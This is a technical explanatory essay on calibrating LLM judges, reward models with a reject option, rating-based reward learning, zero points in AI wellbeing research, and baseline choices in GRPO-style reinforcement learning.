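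estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 60% of all answers. In a random sample of 200, it passes 62% and people pass 51%. The estimated human pass rate for all answers is 60 + (51 − 62) = 49%.

The method guarantees that the estimate, averaged over repeated random samples, equals the result people would have reached by labelling every answer. The judge's average in the sample matches, on average, its average over all the answers, so the two cancel and leave only the human average. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

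A very bad judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

At λ = 0 this estimator does not use the judge's verdicts, and at λ = 1 it is the plain version. The developer picks the λ that minimises the variance. The table compares the methods for the judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, with 200 human labels, a true pass rate of 50% and unlimited judge verdicts.

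| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered estimation | ±6.0 points |
| Same, with the best λ (0.625) | ±5.5 points |

The tuned interval is as narrow as one from 320 human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the plain version is always more precise than the pass-rate correction in large samples. The pass-rate correction does not use the share of good answers in the labelled set, which is informative if the set is a random sample.

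If the labelled set isn't a random sample of the target answers, the pass-rate correction has an advantage because it ignores the share of good answers in the labelled set. Suppose 25% of the labelled answers and 50% of the target answers are good. The judge passes 45% of the labelled answers and 60% of the target answers, so the prediction-powered estimate is 60 + (25 − 45) = 40%, while the pass-rate correction still gives 50%. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar trade-off with their own score-calibration method. It was off by up to 14 points when the labelled set had a different share of good answers from the target set, while the pass-rate correction was off by less than 1 point on average.

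Prediction-powered estimation therefore can't reuse labels on old answers to evaluate a new model either. The developer has to label a fresh sample from each model, and using the judge may save little labelling. Li found that adding the judge to a comparison of two versions of the coding agent on 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks.

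In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used the method at Amazon to decide whether to rewrite shoppers' search queries, many of which mixed Hindi and English. People labelled the results of 100 queries, and a language model judged about 8,400 more. One of three systems had the best estimated performance, and a live test on some of the app's traffic confirmed that it was the best. On public data with 30 labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points with human labels alone and 3.67 after adding 3,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. With 60,000 judged queries, it was 4.45 again. Adding judged queries shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so these figures are probably rough, but they suggest a modest gain at best.

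The guarantee covers only the average. If people grade answers from 1 to 5, the method estimates their mean grade, which depends on the numbers assigned to the grades just as it would if people had graded every answer.

### Two correct answers from two panels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree. In one dataset that Li used, two experts who judged the same 84 attempts at web tasks agreed on 89% of them. Some raters are also stricter than others, so the corrected score depends on who supplied the labels.

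Suppose a second panel applies a higher standard to the answers in the pass-rate example. It fails all the answers that the first panel failed and also a fifth of those that the first panel passed, so it passes 40%. The judge's verdicts are the same as before, and it still accepts 60% of all answers. If it accepted 90% of the answers on which the panels disagree, it accepts 90% of what the second panel calls good and rejects 60% of what that panel calls bad. The correction now gives

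θ = (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%.

Both 50% and 40% are correct, each for its own panel. More labels would narrow the interval around each figure but wouldn't bring the two closer together, and no amount of data from the judge could show which standard to use. The developer has to choose the panel, for example by asking whether the product is for doctors or patients.

The date of the labels matters too, since voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher towards unchanged models within months. A judge calibrated on 2023 labels would keep applying the 2023 standard. Rerunning it on the old labelled answers would show whether its scoring had changed, but not whether people's standards had.

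## A reward model that can reject every answer

Best-of-N always returns one of its candidates, even when all of them are bad. If a company's support chatbot drafts 32 replies to a refund request and every one misstates the policy, the customer still gets the reply with the highest score. Passing the customer to a person would be better, but scores from a reward model trained on pairwise choices can't be used to detect this, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

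In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) propose collecting different data. Labellers can pick one of the answers or reject them all, and the reward model learns from both kinds of choice.

### Rejection as an option with a score of zero

The method adapts a model of consumer choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose a labeller sees answers A and B to a prompt x. Each answer has a fixed value, v(A) or v(B), and rejecting both has a value C(x). The labeller perceives each value with some random noise and picks the option that seems best. If the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of choosing A is

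P(A) = e^v(A) / (e^C(x) + e^v(A) + e^v(B)).

Now divide the top and bottom by e^C(x), and write r(A) for v(A) − C(x), the value of A compared with rejection. This gives

P(A) = e^r(A) / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B)) and P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Frick and colleagues used the same formula to score whole models on Chatbot Arena. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the denominator and leaves

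r(A) = ln( P(A) / P(reject) ).

The reward of an answer is therefore the logarithm of the odds that labellers choose it rather than reject every answer. Rejection has a reward of 0, and an answer has a positive reward if labellers choose it more often than they reject everything.

The table works this out for two prompts.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Rejected both | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
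| First prompt | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.69 | −1.10 | 1.79 |
| Second prompt | 6% | 1% | 93% | −2.74 | −4.53 | 1.79 |

On each prompt, six out of seven labellers who picked an answer chose A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those choices would score A 1.79 higher than the other answer both times, so its scores wouldn't distinguish a prompt with a usable answer from one where nearly everyone rejected both answers.

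Training maximises the probability of the choices that labellers made. Picking A raises A's score and lowers B's, while a rejection lowers both.

The assumption of independent noise can move the zero depending on which answers appear together. Suppose half of labellers accept an answer when it appears alone, so its reward is 0. If it appears next to a near copy of itself, the model predicts that only a third will reject both, as if the copy gave each labeller another chance to find an acceptable answer. But people who dislike the answer will dislike the copy too, so about half will still reject both and about a quarter will choose each copy. The reward is then ln(0.25 / 0.5), or −0.69, so the model now treats a borderline answer as unacceptable.

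Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation here and say that tasks with correlated options need a richer model of the noise. But two answers from the same language model are often similar. Chen and colleagues suggested for Arena that each answer be judged acceptable or not on its own, which would avoid the problem.

### How more candidates lead to more false acceptances

A reward model with a zero can still make a false acceptance, which happens when the selected answer scores above zero although its true reward is below zero. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of them above zero. The chance of a false acceptance is 5% with one answer but 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, with 32, because best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer and only one needs to score above zero. Rho and Lee argue more generally that the risk grows with N on prompts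 where good answers are rare, as long as N is too small for good answers to turn up often.

Their sampling method generates answers in batches and checks the best score after each one:

1. Generate a batch, for example 16 of the 32 answers allowed.
2. Take the highest score among all the answers so far.
3. If it is above the threshold for that number of answers, return that answer and stop.
4. Otherwise generate the next batch. If no batches remain, return the best answer found or decline to answer.

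The fast setting keeps the threshold at 0 and stops at the first answer that seems good enough. The guardrail setting raises the threshold as the number of answers grows. If F(s) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score s or less, the threshold after N answers is

τ_N = F⁻¹( F(0)^(1/N) ),

with a minimum of 0. In the example above, F(0) is 0.95, and 0.95^(1/32) is 0.9984. The threshold for 32 answers is therefore the score that only the top 0.16% of answers to hard prompts exceed. The best of 32 then has a 5% chance of passing, the same as a single answer measured against zero.

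This limit applies to each check separately. In the example, two checks, after 16 and 32 answers, raise the total risk to 7.4%, and eight checks, one after each batch of four answers, raise it to 13%.

The calibration also depends on the reward model's judgment. To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and tested whether fewer than 5% were acceptable. At the significance level they chose, a prompt counted as hard only if the reward model scored at most one of the 150 above zero. If the reward model often overrates a certain type of bad answer, prompts that produce such answers won't count as hard, and the threshold won't account for the error.

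### Results on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters had to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate a labeller's choice, the researchers gave rejecting both continuations a score of 0, added noise to this score and to those of the two continuations, and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

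Under ordinary best-of-N, false acceptances rose from 104 with one answer to 210 with 32. The average sentiment score of the selected answers also rose, so taking more samples still helped overall. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 with the two batch settings, each of which uses up to two batches of 16. Every column adds up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.

| Selected answer | Best-of-32 | Guardrail | Fast setting |
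|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, scored above threshold | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, scored above threshold | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable, scored below threshold | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable, scored below threshold | 74 | 548 | 73 |

The threshold in the first column is already the new zero. A system that always returned its best answer would have delivered all 387 unacceptable answers. Withholding every answer that scored below zero would remove 177 of them, along with 74 acceptable ones, which seems a good trade for most purposes.

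The guardrail cuts the remaining false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it withholds 44% of the selected answers, and most of the answers it withholds are acceptable. Its recall, the share of acceptable answers it lets through, is 65.7%, compared with 95.4% for best-of-32. The fast setting reduces the average time per prompt by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32.

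The labellers in this experiment were simulated and very tolerant. By the formula above, when both answers had the worst possible sentiment, they would still pick one 42% of the time instead of rejecting both. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a fixed zero from noisy choices. Rejection had the same value for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model can learn a standard that changes with the prompt.

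### Rejections that developers drop

Real labels of this kind have existed for some time. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee report that the dataset's creators used the label only to exclude those samples during data cleaning.

The share of rejections sets the zero, so removing even some of them shifts it. On the second prompt, 93% of labellers rejected both answers. If a developer discards rejections until they make up 20% of the data, A's share grows to 69% and its reward rises from −2.74 to 1.23. An answer that almost everyone rejected now counts as acceptable. The gap between A and B is still 1.79, so a test of pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal the error. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing the data. They suggest treating a high share of rejections as a sign that the language model producing the answers needs more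 training.

Selecting prompts can distort the zero in the other direction. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven experts in Islamic ethics and related fields label answers from three language models as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only the prompts with at least one unacceptable answer, to find and correct failures. These labels would contain far more rejections than ordinary use produces, so a reward model trained on them would probably give scores that are too low. The team instead paired the unacceptable answers with ones that experts had written or revised, making about 5,400 preference pairs. A pairwise loss on these pairs uses only the order and ignores the experts' absolute judgment that one answer in each pair was unacceptable.

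### Whether rejection is just one more comparison

A defender of ordinal data could reply that this method still uses only comparisons. Labellers compare rejection with the answers just as they compare the answers with each other, and the reward is an ordinary score gap between an answer and rejection. If datasets always let labellers reject every answer, their choices alone would be enough.

An ordering seems to be enough to place the boundary between answers to return and answers to withhold, provided that rejection is one of the options ranked. If a labeller ranks A above rejection and rejection above B, the system can return A and withhold B without an absolute scale. Pairwise datasets lack the comparison between an answer and rejection, but it is cheap to collect.

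But an ordering is not enough to decide how cautious to be when the scores may be wrong. Compared with best-of-32 and a threshold of zero, the guardrail delivers 147 fewer unacceptable answers and 486 fewer acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if an unacceptable answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, both measured against giving no answer. It may well be worthwhile for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but surely not for one that suggests film titles. The choice depends on how much better an acceptable answer is than no answer, and how much worse an unacceptable one is. Both could be estimated from people's choices between lotteries or the payments they state. The sizes of the fitted rewards reflect how consistently labellers choose, rather than how much good or harm an answer does.

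The zero also moves with the prompt. Rho and Lee expect labellers to have a higher threshold for a factual question that requires precision than for a creative request where small errors are tolerable. A reward of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1 against rejection in both cases, but the factual answer may have had to be much better to get it. The method learns only the difference between an answer's value and the threshold, so a low reward could come from a poor answer or a strict standard. That difference is enough to decide whether to deliver an answer, but averaging these rewards over many prompts measures how far answers exceed people's tolerance, not how good they are.

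Even on a single prompt, the zero depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the chatbot's best reply to the refund request is worth 4 to the customer. A human agent's answer is worth 6 if it comes at once and 2 if it comes the next day. Relative to the human's answer, the chatbot's reply has a reward of −2 during office hours and +2 at night, so the chatbot should hand over in the first case and answer in the second. Labellers usually move on to the next item after clicking "reject", so each has to imagine what the user would get instead unless the instructions specify it.

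A developer who changes the fallback therefore needs a new zero. Subtracting a constant would be enough if the new fallback were better by the same amount on every prompt, but a human agent helps much more with a refund dispute than with a request for a limerick. People's standards also drift, as the Arena votes showed. Ordinal data can set a zero when people are allowed to reject every answer, but that zero holds only for the fallback they had and the period when they chose.

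### Rating classes with fixed boundaries

Another way to get a zero point is to have people rate one behaviour at a time in named classes. Robotics researchers do this in rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out the weakness of pairwise comparison that this method addresses, which is that a person comparing two poor attempts at a task can at best call them equal and cannot say that both are poor.

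In the rating-based method, a person watches a recording of the robot and calls it, for example, bad, neutral or good. The reward model predicts a return G for the recording, which is the total of its rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fixed boundaries B₀, B₁, B₂ and B₃ divide that range into classes, and the predicted probability of class i is proportional to

e^(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)).

When G lies between a class's two boundaries, the product is negative and that class is the most likely. The constant k controls how sharply the probability falls outside the boundaries. With boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and k = 30, a return of 0.5 has a 93% chance of a "neutral" rating. A return of exactly 1/3 is equally likely to be rated "bad" or "neutral", so that boundary acts as a zero point between the two ratings. If people rate a recording "bad", training lowers its return towards the middle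 of the bottom class, even if it is the best attempt so far.

Whether a learned evaluator carries an absolute scale depends on how developers rescale the returns. If they set the lowest return in the data to 0 and the highest to 1, the best attempt always gets 1, no matter how people rated it.

Kharyal and colleagues object to the boundaries because developers have to choose them in advance, and because the loss pulls all the returns in a class towards its midpoint, although some "good" attempts are better than others. Their alternative, R4, takes one recording from each class, ranks the recordings by predicted return and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and class. If recordings in classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

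R4 uses only the order of the classes, so adding a constant to every return leaves the loss unchanged. In simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat existing methods that learn from ratings or preferences, and it beat the boundary method on two tasks where people supplied the ratings. Dropping the fixed level evidently did not harm training in these tasks.

The ratings still contain a boundary. If they are consistent and R4 has learned their order, every "bad" recording has a lower return than every "neutral" one, and the developer can place a pass mark between the two groups. This doesn't work when people have rated every recording bad, because R4 has nothing to rank. Kharyal and colleagues also let the classes change during training, so that several grades of poor behaviour later merge into a single "low quality" class. They relate this to research on how people adjust their internal standards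 over time. The pass mark would therefore have to be tied to a class whose meaning stays the same.

### A zero point in language models' own choices

Researchers have also looked for a zero point in the preferences that language models report. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. The paper reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones.

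*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes and criticises the method. The researchers put two conversation transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a Thurstone model to many such choices, with a separate spread for each experience. Across 56 models, they found these reports reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models.

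Because the question is worded so that a model can choose between two unpleasant experiences, its choice doesn't show whether either was pleasant. After locating the zero, Ren and colleagues could give each utility a sign. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the project, lists average values by type of conversation, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for a user attempting a jailbreak. Legal and compliance tasks, at +0.13, and handling nonsensical input, at −0.04, are close to zero.

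The researchers also had models compare bundles of several experiences, and Williams accepts that the results suggest cardinal utilities. Bundles can in principle also fix a zero point, if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its experiences. Suppose the fitted utilities are 3 for experience A, 2 for experience B and 1 for the two together. Each figure includes the same unknown constant once, so the constant is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Subtracting it gives −1 for A, −2 for B and −3 for both. Both experiences must be negative, despite their positive fitted utilities, because adding either one to the other lowers the utility.

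This reasoning depends on the assumption that the values of experiences add. A second insult in the same conversation may count for less than the first, and it is less clear what it means to combine two experiences than to put two weights on a scale.

Two other measures partly agree with the fitted utilities. Models rated from 1 to 7 how happy an experience made them, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities across 42 models. Models that had a tool for ending the conversation also tended to use it more in conversations with lower utility. But a correlation stays the same if every utility shifts by a constant, so neither result helps to locate the zero. It would be better to check whether experiences with a utility of 0 get a rating of 4, which the scale defines as "neither happy nor unhappy".

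The project's headline comparison depends on where zero is set. It uses an index of the share of interactions in which a model has no confidently negative experience, and larger models score as less happy on it than smaller ones from the same company. Lowering every utility by 0.2 would not change any model's choices, but it would make the utility of legal tasks negative and could change the index by different amounts for different models.

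Even if the zero is in the right place, Williams questions what it separates. The utilities may express preferences or learned judgments, with nothing that works like pleasure or pain. A model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might end those conversations and also report that they made it sad. That would explain the low values for jailbreaks and violent threats. It doesn't easily explain why conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34, though a model that has learned what people find upsetting might score them low too.

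The tool for ending conversations gives a model an outside option, so the point where the model is as likely to leave as to stay could in principle serve as a behavioural zero. But Williams notes that the link between utility and leaving was much stronger in some models than in others. The researchers also didn't test whether altering the models' internal states caused them to leave, or whether models try to prolong good experiences.

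Fitted utilities can predict choices very well and still be a poor guide to other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' pairwise choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour in experiments. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers attribute functional welfare to a model only if several measures agree and if it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Researchers could apply the same tests to a zero point, for instance by checking whether the bundles, the 1–7 ratings and the decisions to leave all give the same one.

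The equivalent question about people is also unsettled. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) considers where a life stops being good on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10. Setting the neutral point at 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. The case for 5 is that someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has neutral wellbeing. But 5 is arguably too high, because the neutral point is also meant to be where death is neither good nor bad for the person, and many people who are dissatisfied with their lives would still much rather live. Any particular choice between 0 and 5 is arguably ad hoc.

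## Reinforcement learning that rewards the least bad answer

Even if an evaluator has a zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, training may not use it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer for scoring higher than the model's other answers to the same prompt. When all the answers are unacceptable, training still makes the least bad one more likely.

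### A new zero for every group

The model generates a group of G answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments), and an evaluator gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

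*What Broke & Why* (2026) defends this design on the grounds that all the answers in a group face the same prompt, so subtracting the mean cancels out the prompt's difficulty. An older approach uses a second network to estimate that difficulty, and the estimate can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* adds that the method suits reward models because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Such a model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so subtracting the mean removes no information that the comparisons provided.

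Subtracting the group's mean loses information if the evaluator's zero is meaningful. Suppose negative rewards mark failures, and four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean is −1.75, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.75 before the division, even though it is also a failure. The table compares this group with three others.

| Rewards | Last answer minus the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
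|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| −2, −2, −2, 2 | +3 | +1.73 |
| −2, −2, −2, −1.99 | +0.0075 | +1.73 |

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore treats the rewards for each prompt as an interval scale with its own zero and unit. Because each prompt has its own unit, GRPO loses the ability to compare the size of improvements across prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum's payments were meant to provide.

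### Groups in which every answer fails

With pass/fail rewards, all failed answers get the same reward. If every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every answer passes.

Groups whose answers all get the same reward can be the majority. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model on grade-school mathematics. All four answers failed in 54.75% of the groups, and all four passed in another 14.5%.

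*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards these groups and keeps generating answers until it has enough groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Adding this step raised the system's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. However, the filter makes hard prompts look easier than they are. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, an average of 17.6% of the answers are correct in the groups of eight that pass the filter. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that advantages in the remaining groups are, on average, too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones.

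### A floor under the baseline

The number that training subtracts from each reward is called the baseline. In November 2025, researchers at the chip company Cerebras proposed a floor for it, and they revised the paper in 2026. The method that Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *CoRPO* uses

baseline = max(c, group mean),

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With c = 0, the rewards −2, −2, −2 and −1 become the advantages, so training discourages all four answers. The last one gets −1 instead of +0.75. When the group mean is above 0, the baseline is the same as GRPO's, and correct answers have to compete with one another.

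Garg and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model saw a correct and an incorrect solution and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. It received a positive reward if it rated the correct one higher, −1 for a tie or a small error, and −2 for a large error. In one example, it rated the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1, and received a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this output an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

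The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training problems | Test problems | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

GRPO did better on the kind of problem used in training, and CoRPO did slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns reasoning that transfers better. The contrast was clearest for the code-trained models on medium-difficulty problems, where GRPO led by 4.3 points on code and trailed by 4.1 on mathematics. But the test sets had only 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, and a lead of 0.2 points is negligible.

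The paper also reports how often at least one of the 16 attempts was right. By this measure, the code-trained CoRPO model scored 90.1% on mathematics and the GRPO model 88.8%. This is a poor measure for a task with so few possible outcomes. A model that chose its ratings at random would rate the correct solution higher 37.5% of the time, and would almost always do so at least once in 16 attempts, so a higher score could just mean that the ratings varied more.

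Both methods discarded groups with identical rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what CoRPO could learn from a group in which every answer fails equally badly.

### Why favouring the least bad answer can be correct

A model has to assign its probability to some answers, even when every answer it can give is a failure. If the evaluator correctly ranks some failures as less bad than others, moving probability towards those improves the model. For example, a checker that becomes less confident in its mistakes has improved, even though it is still wrong.

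CoRPO does this too. Suppose a model gives answer A 25% of the time, for a reward of −1, and answer B 75% of the time, for a reward of −2. Each answer has its own logit, and the table shows how much one sampled answer raises or lowers A's logit.

| Baseline | Push on A when the model gives A | Push on A when it gives B | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 (the mean) | +0.56 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
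| 0 (the threshold) | −0.75 | +0.50 | +0.19 |

With the threshold as the baseline, training discourages A every time it appears. But it discourages B more strongly and more often, and the probability taken from B goes to A. On average, A's probability rises exactly as much as it does with the mean as the baseline.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the general proof. The gradient is the direction in which training moves the model's weights, and a baseline b changes its expected value by b times

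Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, and the group mean does depend on it. But the paper shows that subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers. In the group of four failures, the last reward is 1 above the mean of the other three, and three quarters of that is 0.75.

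*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists CoRPO among methods that have the same objective as GRPO without the division and differ only in the baseline. This result applies to pass/fail rewards and very large groups. So although CoRPO never gives a sampled failure a positive advantage, this doesn't stop training from favouring the least bad failure on average.

### Small groups and seldom-sampled answers

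Two baselines with the same average effect can still produce different models, because each update uses only a few answers. When GRPO raises the probability of a failure, it takes probability from other answers, perhaps including a correct one the model hasn't tried yet. When CoRPO lowers the probability of every failure in a group, that probability goes to answers outside the group, good or bad.

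The optimiser, which turns gradients into changes in the model's weights, can widen the difference. Decugis and colleagues calculate that under Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, even very unlikely words get a sizeable push if the advantages in a group don't sum to zero. In their experiments, giving failures more weight spread the model's probability more evenly. This can help a model that has settled on a few patterns too early, but too much of it undoes earlier training.

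Early in CoRPO's training, positive advantages contributed about 30% as much to the loss as negative ones, while under GRPO the two contributed about equally. CoRPO's slightly better transfer may therefore come from discouraging more answers in general rather than from identifying which ones are acceptable.

Nie and colleagues found a much larger effect with pass/fail rewards. They compared the group mean with a fixed baseline, under which every pass gets +1 and every failure −1. When every answer in a group fails, training with the fixed baseline makes them all less likely, which on average raises the chance of a success. With groups of four, the fixed baseline reached 73.8% accuracy on the mathematics test, compared with 28.4% for the group mean and 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, the gap between the two methods narrowed to 85.8% versus 81.7%. The group-mean version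 also divided by the standard deviation, so the baseline wasn't the only difference.

The level of reward also matters when a model could decline to answer but rarely does. Suppose declining gets a reward of 0 and the model does it once in 1,000 answers, while its other answers get −1 or −2. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 125 will include a refusal. When the baseline is the group mean, as in GRPO, the advantages in each group without a refusal sum to zero and have no net effect on the logit for declining. With a threshold of 0, each of those groups raises that logit slightly. The average effect is nearly the same, but under GRPO it comes in rare, large steps, and a short training run may include hardly any of them.

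A threshold is still a weak way to teach a model to decline, because wrong answers outside the group gain probability too. Adding a refusal to every group would be more direct, but the argument about baselines depends on the current model having generated the answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the choice of baseline can change the objective when the answers come from another source. Lowering the baseline, for example, also trains the model to imitate the supplied answers.

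### Dividing by the standard deviation

The argument about baselines doesn't cover the division either, because dividing changes how much each prompt counts. In the first table, an answer that was better than the other failures by 0.01 got the same advantage as a real success. If a judge's scores for equally bad answers differ slightly because of noise, the division scales that noise up to a full-sized advantage. CoRPO's floor would prevent this for failures if the threshold were in the right place.

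The division can also give too much weight to luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. On a multiple-choice question, that one correct answer may have been a guess.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the three methods as different treatments of the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, DAPO discards groups where it is zero, and Dr. GRPO, proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leaves out the division.

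The practical effect of the division seems to depend on the task. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 23.4% on competition mathematics with the division and 23.5% without it, and attributes the small difference to pass/fail rewards without noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for a model trained to express its uncertainty faithfully, leaving out the division raised the average score by 0.06.

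### Where the threshold comes from

CoRPO's experiment had a reliable threshold because the researchers knew which solution was correct. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, also rely on known answers, although they want to replace absolute scores with ranks. They argue that reward-model scores vary too widely to give stable advantages. Their method adds a bonus for rank to the pass/fail reward. With it, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.9% with GRPO. But they also cap any wrong answer's advantage at 0.001, so the best of several wrong answers is barely reinforced.

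A language-model judge that grades open-ended answers may have no such boundary. Garg and colleagues designed CoRPO partly for uncalibrated scores, but they acknowledge that the choice of threshold is open in that case. They suggest placing it near the judge's nominal pass mark and near the average reward on prompts of medium difficulty, but these can conflict. If the pass mark is 6 out of 10 and the model averages 3 on medium prompts, the average describes how well the model currently does, not what a user would accept.

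Suppose the developer chooses 6. If the judge is lenient and gives wrong answers 7 or 8, the group mean is above the threshold and the floor has no effect. If the judge is severe and gives correct answers 5 and wrong ones 3, training discourages both. The correct answers still gain on average, since the threshold only changes the baseline, but small groups make this less certain.

Human labels could help place the threshold. But a threshold that catches most failures at the start of training may miss many by the end if the judge, like Li's, scores the failures of more capable models more leniently.
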